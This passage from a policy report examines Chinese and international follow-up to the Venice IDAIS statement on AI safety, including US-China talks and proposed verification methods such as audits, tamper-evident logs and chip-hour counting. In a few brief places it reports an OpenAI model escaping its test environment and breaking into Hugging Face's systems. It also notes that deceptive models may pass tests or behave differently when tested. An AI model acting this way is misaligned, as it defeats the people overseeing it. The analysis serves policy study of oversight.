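The framework also omits the Venice proposal's requirement that developers convince a national authority, which would have made the framework enforceable. It is guidance, and no authority checks whether developers follow it.

### What CnAISDA and its members have done since

At WAIC 2025, CnAISDA organised a plenary session on development and safety, the first at the conference to focus explicitly on AI safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. The conference also issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which proposed shared platforms for safety testing and a global system for exchanging information about threats. No government department publicly took responsibility for carrying it out.

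Since then the members seem to have done more than the network itself. CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). Zeng co-leads an AI safety programme at the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led forum with close ties to the country's internet regulator. The World Internet Conference (2026) reported in March that he was preparing a new study there on frontier risks.

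An earlier report from the same forum contains one of the closest Chinese parallels to the first Venice proposal. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the report called for cross-border early warning and for international emergency protocols under which countries could suspend dangerous experiments and halt the deployment of models. The protocols resemble the joint contingency plan in the Venice statement, which Zeng had signed. But the forum's official accounts of its main sessions did not address AI safety.

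CnAISDA's own event at WAIC 2026 was a closed evening meeting on 18 July for more than 70 people, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States and Singapore. Yao told them that the main risks were misuse, long-term loss of control and "cognitive erosion". According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), CnAISDA will promote research on evaluation and safety standards while "representing China" abroad. That role is slightly larger than in 2025, but it still does not include testing or supervision.

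*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives two visitors' differing impressions of the conference. Paul Triolo saw a maturing network in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tools for testing models, while institutes in Beijing work out which risks matter. He also found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to other companies' models before release. It develops models itself, so it would be judging its competitors. Alvin Wang Graylin reported that regulators still use "safety" mainly to mean information control, and he thought proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win their support.

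Both can be right. Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control in his speech at the conference and called for an early-warning system, but the officials who approve models may keep checking mainly for political content. Xi's interest can also be explained without IDAIS. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Xiaomeng Lu points out that Chinese models are now close to the frontier and that China needs to address other countries' concerns if it wants to lead.

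### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed an international AI organisation at WAIC 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement that created it, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The founders include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, but no major Western democracy.

The Venice signatories had also asked for an international body, but they wanted it to secure minimum safety precautions. According to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), WAICO's main aim is to help developing countries build and use AI. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in 2023.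 By that account, WAICO's origins predate the Venice statement by a year. WAICO could take on safety standards later, but without the United States it could not set common rules for the companies that build the most advanced models.

### Are there binding rules?

China already had one thing the Venice signatories wanted. Since 2023, developers of public chatbots and image generators have had to register them and give regulators access before release. By the end of 2024, 302 systems had gone through this process. Its tests mainly cover political content, discrimination and commercial violations. Regulators could add questions about cyberattacks or deception to the existing process, while most other governments would have to build a new one.

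So far their work on frontier risks has mostly been guidance. TC260 released a second version of its framework in September 2025, and a third followed in September 2026. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in the second version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI, but it creates no new binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

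Other rules do bind companies but have different aims. A regulation on AI companions, in force since July 2026, tightens protection for children. Export rules from October require companies to register some transfers of AI technology in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). China also issued rules for AI agents in 2026, which Bangkokbiznews' *จีนมองไปถึงวันที่เอไอหลุดการควบคุม เริ่มวางกฎตั้งแต่ปี 2567* (2026) presents as part of the country's preparations for loss of control over AI. None of these accounts describes a requirement to prove that a frontier model is safe before release.

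That could change, because in November 2026 officials were preparing safety standards to cover AI systems from development to deployment, along with legislation on data, computing power and important applications. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, gives no date for either.

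## Were the calls for verification and for a scientists' channel between the US and China taken up?

Safety rules in one country reassure its rival only if the rival can see that companies follow them. The Venice signatories thought scientists could make that possible, and wanted scientists from several countries to build verification methods together and test them for weaknesses. In the version of the statement that Gardels printed, they wrote that verification methods trusted by all sides "have allowed, and could allow again, states to commit to specific international agreements".

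Researchers have since worked on verification methods, and many people have repeated the call for verification, but neither the United States nor China is known to have agreed to let the other check its AI systems. The two governments opened official talks on AI in 2026. These grew out of trade negotiations, and neither side has announced a role for scientists in them.

### What each method can show

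The Venice signatories named three routes to verification: independent audits, software audit trails and mechanisms on AI chips.

Auditors who visit a company can read internal records, question staff and repeat the developer's tests, so they may find out that managers overruled a safety team or that a published test result is wrong. But they see the company only during their visits, and they depend on what it lets them see. A state is also unlikely to give a rival's auditors access to models that its armed forces use.

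A software audit trail is a log that computers keep as they work. Developers can make it tamper-evident by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the one before. If someone later changes an entry, the codes no longer match, and an inspector can see that the record was altered. The inspector could still miss a training run on machines that keep no log, because it would leave no gap in the logs of other machines.

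A chip could count its operations and sign the total with a secret key that its owner cannot extract. The signed total would be harder to fake than a log, since the owner would have to break into the chip. The chip could show how much work it did, and perhaps which program it ran, but not what the program was for. Both states would also have to trust whoever designed the chip. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent sees few Chinese orders for the American chips that China may still buy, as China tries to build its own. If that continues, mechanisms in American chips will cover a shrinking share of China's computing.

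### What chip-hours prove

Suppose two states agree to declare every training run of more than 10^26 operations, and one state has a data centre with 20,000 chips. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second but in practice achieves 40% of that. Together the chips do 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days, and uses about 69 million chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour).

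If inspectors confirm that the centre has used only 14.4 million chip-hours, which is 30 days' work, they know it cannot have finished such a run. They can conclude this without relying on the operator's 40% figure, because the run would take 58 days even at full speed. But they do need to know the chips' real top speed, which is higher when they calculate with less precise numbers.

Confirmed chip-hours therefore give an upper limit on how large a training run could have been, but they don't show how the resulting model behaves. A model trained with 10^26 operations may be harmless, and a smaller one may help people make weapons, especially as developers learn to get more out of the same computing power. The count also leaves out chips that the inspectors don't know about, and a company that downloads somebody else's model doesn't need a large run. Inspectors can use chip-hours to check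 compliance with a rule about the size of training runs, but for a red line about deception they need to test the model itself, and a deceptive model may be able to pass those tests.

### The proposals

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined how countries could check each other's claims under three example policy goals. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. They found that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place.

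That makes an agreement possible sooner, but the difficulty becomes political rather than technical. The Venice signatories wanted methods that protect privacy because states and companies do not like to open their laboratories to outsiders. Scher and Thiergart accept that their plan depends on "significant political will".

A second report, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), draws on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. According to the report, researchers had proposed many verification mechanisms without working out how to combine them. It proposes six layers of verification. Some rely on security features inside the chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers.

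If each of six layers missed half of all violations (an invented figure) and the layers failed independently, only one violation in 64 would escape all six. Real layers would be less independent, because a government that controlled the chip factory and could frighten the staff might defeat several at once. The report also warns that badly combined mechanisms can create new weaknesses. It says researchers have yet to examine many questions of implementation in any detail, which makes feasibility hard to judge. Much of the equipment still has to be built and tested against determined cheating.

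There is little evidence that Venice influenced this work. Scher and Thiergart's report is dated November 2024, two months after the Venice meeting, so they had probably done much of the work already. The 2025 report cites the history of arms control as its precedent. As of early December 2026, the global verification funds did not appear to have been set up.

### Who repeated the demand

The broadest appeal came in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including all four IDAIS conveners and at least six other Venice signatories: Hinton, Xue, Zeng, Hadfield, Trager and Mary Robinson. BAAI and Z.ai, as Zhipu now calls itself, signed as organisations. (The "SAIF" among the organisations is the Safe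 AI Fund, which is not the body that runs IDAIS.)

The organisers note that leading scientists from the US and China have already asked for specific red lines. The organisers probably mean IDAIS, but the description fits the Beijing statement better than the Venice one. The call does not endorse particular red lines and leaves scientists and diplomats to define them in later talks. Its deadline is less than a month away, and governments are far from agreeing.

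The Singapore Consensus, which scientists drew up in 2025 and revised in 2026, is a research agenda, so it calls for less government action. It sorts safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once they are in use. The 2025 version lists some verification work among the areas where competitors gain by cooperating, as rival aircraft makers do when they share safety information. The agenda continues the Venice discussion of verification among many of the same people, but it doesn't provide the money or the international body that the Venice signatories wanted.

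*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), by Dong Ting, makes a more pointed Chinese case for verification. Dong works at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which Fu Ying founded, but does not mention IDAIS. Dong writes that Washington is little reassured by Chinese safety pledges that outsiders cannot check, while Beijing thinks that tests designed around American companies' closed models serve those companies. Dong proposes that the two countries cooperate before they rebuild trust, rather than after, as is usually proposed. The United States and the Soviet Union did this when they relied on satellites, seismic monitoring and inspections instead of each other's good intentions.

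Dong wants systems to keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Mathematical proofs could show whether some of the code that models write does what it should, and cryptography could prove facts to outsiders without exposing a model's weights or data. Dong admits that models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when tested, so no single certificate would be enough.

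Dong supports the third Venice proposal, on verification research, but is suspicious of the second, the safety assurance framework. Dong thinks the terms "safety case" and "frontier threshold", which are close to the framework's language, also serve American industrial policy. Chinese support for verification therefore does not imply support for the other Venice proposals, even at the university that several of the signatories came from.

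The October 2026 letter from more than 400 scientists proposes an international body but, unlike the Venice statement, does not ask for states to check one another. According to Nichols, the body would standardise how developers contain AI systems during tests and record every failure. David Lie of the University of Toronto, who signed the letter, said the drafters had consulted people in both AI and computer security. The immediate reason for the letter was a series of incidents that began in the summer, when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

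### The Pugwash comparison

Gardels compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences. In 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell appealed to scientists from East and West to meet and propose ways to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons. About thirty came to the first conference, in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. Gardels thinks the conferences helped bring about several treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

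In both series, scientists from rival powers meet to discuss a danger they understand better than most politicians. But governments owned the nuclear weapons, so a physicist who persuaded a government had persuaded the people in charge of them, whereas private companies build most of the leading AI models. Gardels hopes that "disinterested scientists" will carry moral weight, but the Venice signatories included people from the AI companies Anthropic and Zhipu.

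Nuclear explosions are also easier to detect than AI training runs. They shake the ground far beyond a country's borders, whereas a training run gives off heat and uses a lot of electricity, just like other work in a data centre. Even so, the test ban of 1963 did not cover underground tests, because seismologists had trouble telling small ones from earthquakes and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Scientists had narrowed the dispute but could not settle it. Negotiators on AI would start with worse detection instruments and would have to deal with models that change within months.

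### Official talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, before the Venice meeting. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The official dialogue lapsed under Donald Trump, but he and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

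The first session took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi visited Washington later that month, and the governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still called it artificial intelligence.

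The channel is the closest thing in these agreements to the Venice proposals on incidents. However, people in Washington have likened it to the Cold War hotline, which is a simpler explanation for the idea. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A hotline also provides no way to verify what either side says. If an AI system attacks an American power company and Beijing says no Chinese laboratory was involved, Washington still has to decide whether to believe it.

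CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough at the summit, but reported analysts' reasonable argument that the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Regular meetings would also give technical experts somewhere to bring proposals. CnAISDA could be a Chinese counterpart for American safety researchers, though the September announcements did not mention it.

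When a reporter asked whether the bilateral talks would be enough to govern AI globally, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump rejects global regulation altogether. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen on 19 November he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

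They did agree in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. As Bessent described it to CNBC, this agreement goes further than the nuclear pledge of 2024. But he also spoke more narrowly of "major military actions", so it is unclear whether the agreement covers smaller ones, and he described no way for either side to check that the other complies. AsiaOne's account of the meeting does not mention a session of the new AI dialogue, although the next round was due that month.

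The arguments about chips continued, as *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions, including on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Beijing has an obvious reason to be wary of verification tools, since those that could confirm the size of a Chinese training run could also help Washington enforce its export controls. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

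### The case against the dialogues

Signatories of IDAIS statements can't commit their governments to anything. The usual reply is that this is the advantage of a Track 2 dialogue, where experts talk without negotiating for their governments. They can discuss an inspection scheme without anyone at home having to defend it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, makes the stronger claim that statements such as those from Ditchley and Beijing have "informed" later official negotiations, but it does not give Venice as an example.

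The ITU's source for that claim is *Promising topics for US–China dialogues on AI safety and governance* (2025), whose first author, Saad Siddiqui, worked for SAIF. The study compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries and found common concerns, such as the reliability and transparency of AI systems. These shared concerns are useful for choosing an agenda, but they do not show that a dialogue influenced a negotiation. The ITU also makes the more modest point that participants have worked on practical matters such as model registration and risk evaluation. For this it cites a 2025 paper on the benefits and risks of such dialogues by Oliver Guest, who co-wrote the Carnegie study of CnAISDA. Experts can do that work without a mandate, but a government still has to want to use the results.

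The circle of participants is also small. Zeng, for example, signed the first three statements, according to International Dialogues on AI Safety, and more than half of the Shanghai signatories had signed in Venice. The circle also overlaps with the people who write about the dialogues, since Trager and Brian Tse both worked on the paper by Blomquist and colleagues. Regular participants can build on earlier discussions and speak more frankly to people they know, but their agreement is poor evidence of what a sceptical official in either capital would accept. The Global Call drew many more people, but most of them already wanted stricter rules.

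Security officials may worry more about leaks. A study summarised by Synapse Social, a research aggregator, warns that international cooperation on AI safety may advance harmful capabilities, expose sensitive information or let one partner tamper with a system that both use. The study covers four areas of cooperation and suggests that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable. This supports the Venice signatories' choice of verification as a joint project, since two countries can design a way to count chip-hours without showing each other how to train a better model.

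Former American officials argue in Chow's report that Washington learns from talks on AI safety too, gaining valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably learn the same things about the United States, so this supports careful preparation more than it proves that the United States benefits more than China.

Either government can also use talks as propaganda. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining an advantage, according to Asia Times (2026). After the Shenzhen agreement, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that American laboratories must keep their lead. Scientists can't prevent this, but a shared test is harder to misrepresent than a broadly worded joint statement if researchers in both countries can run the test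 and publish what they find.
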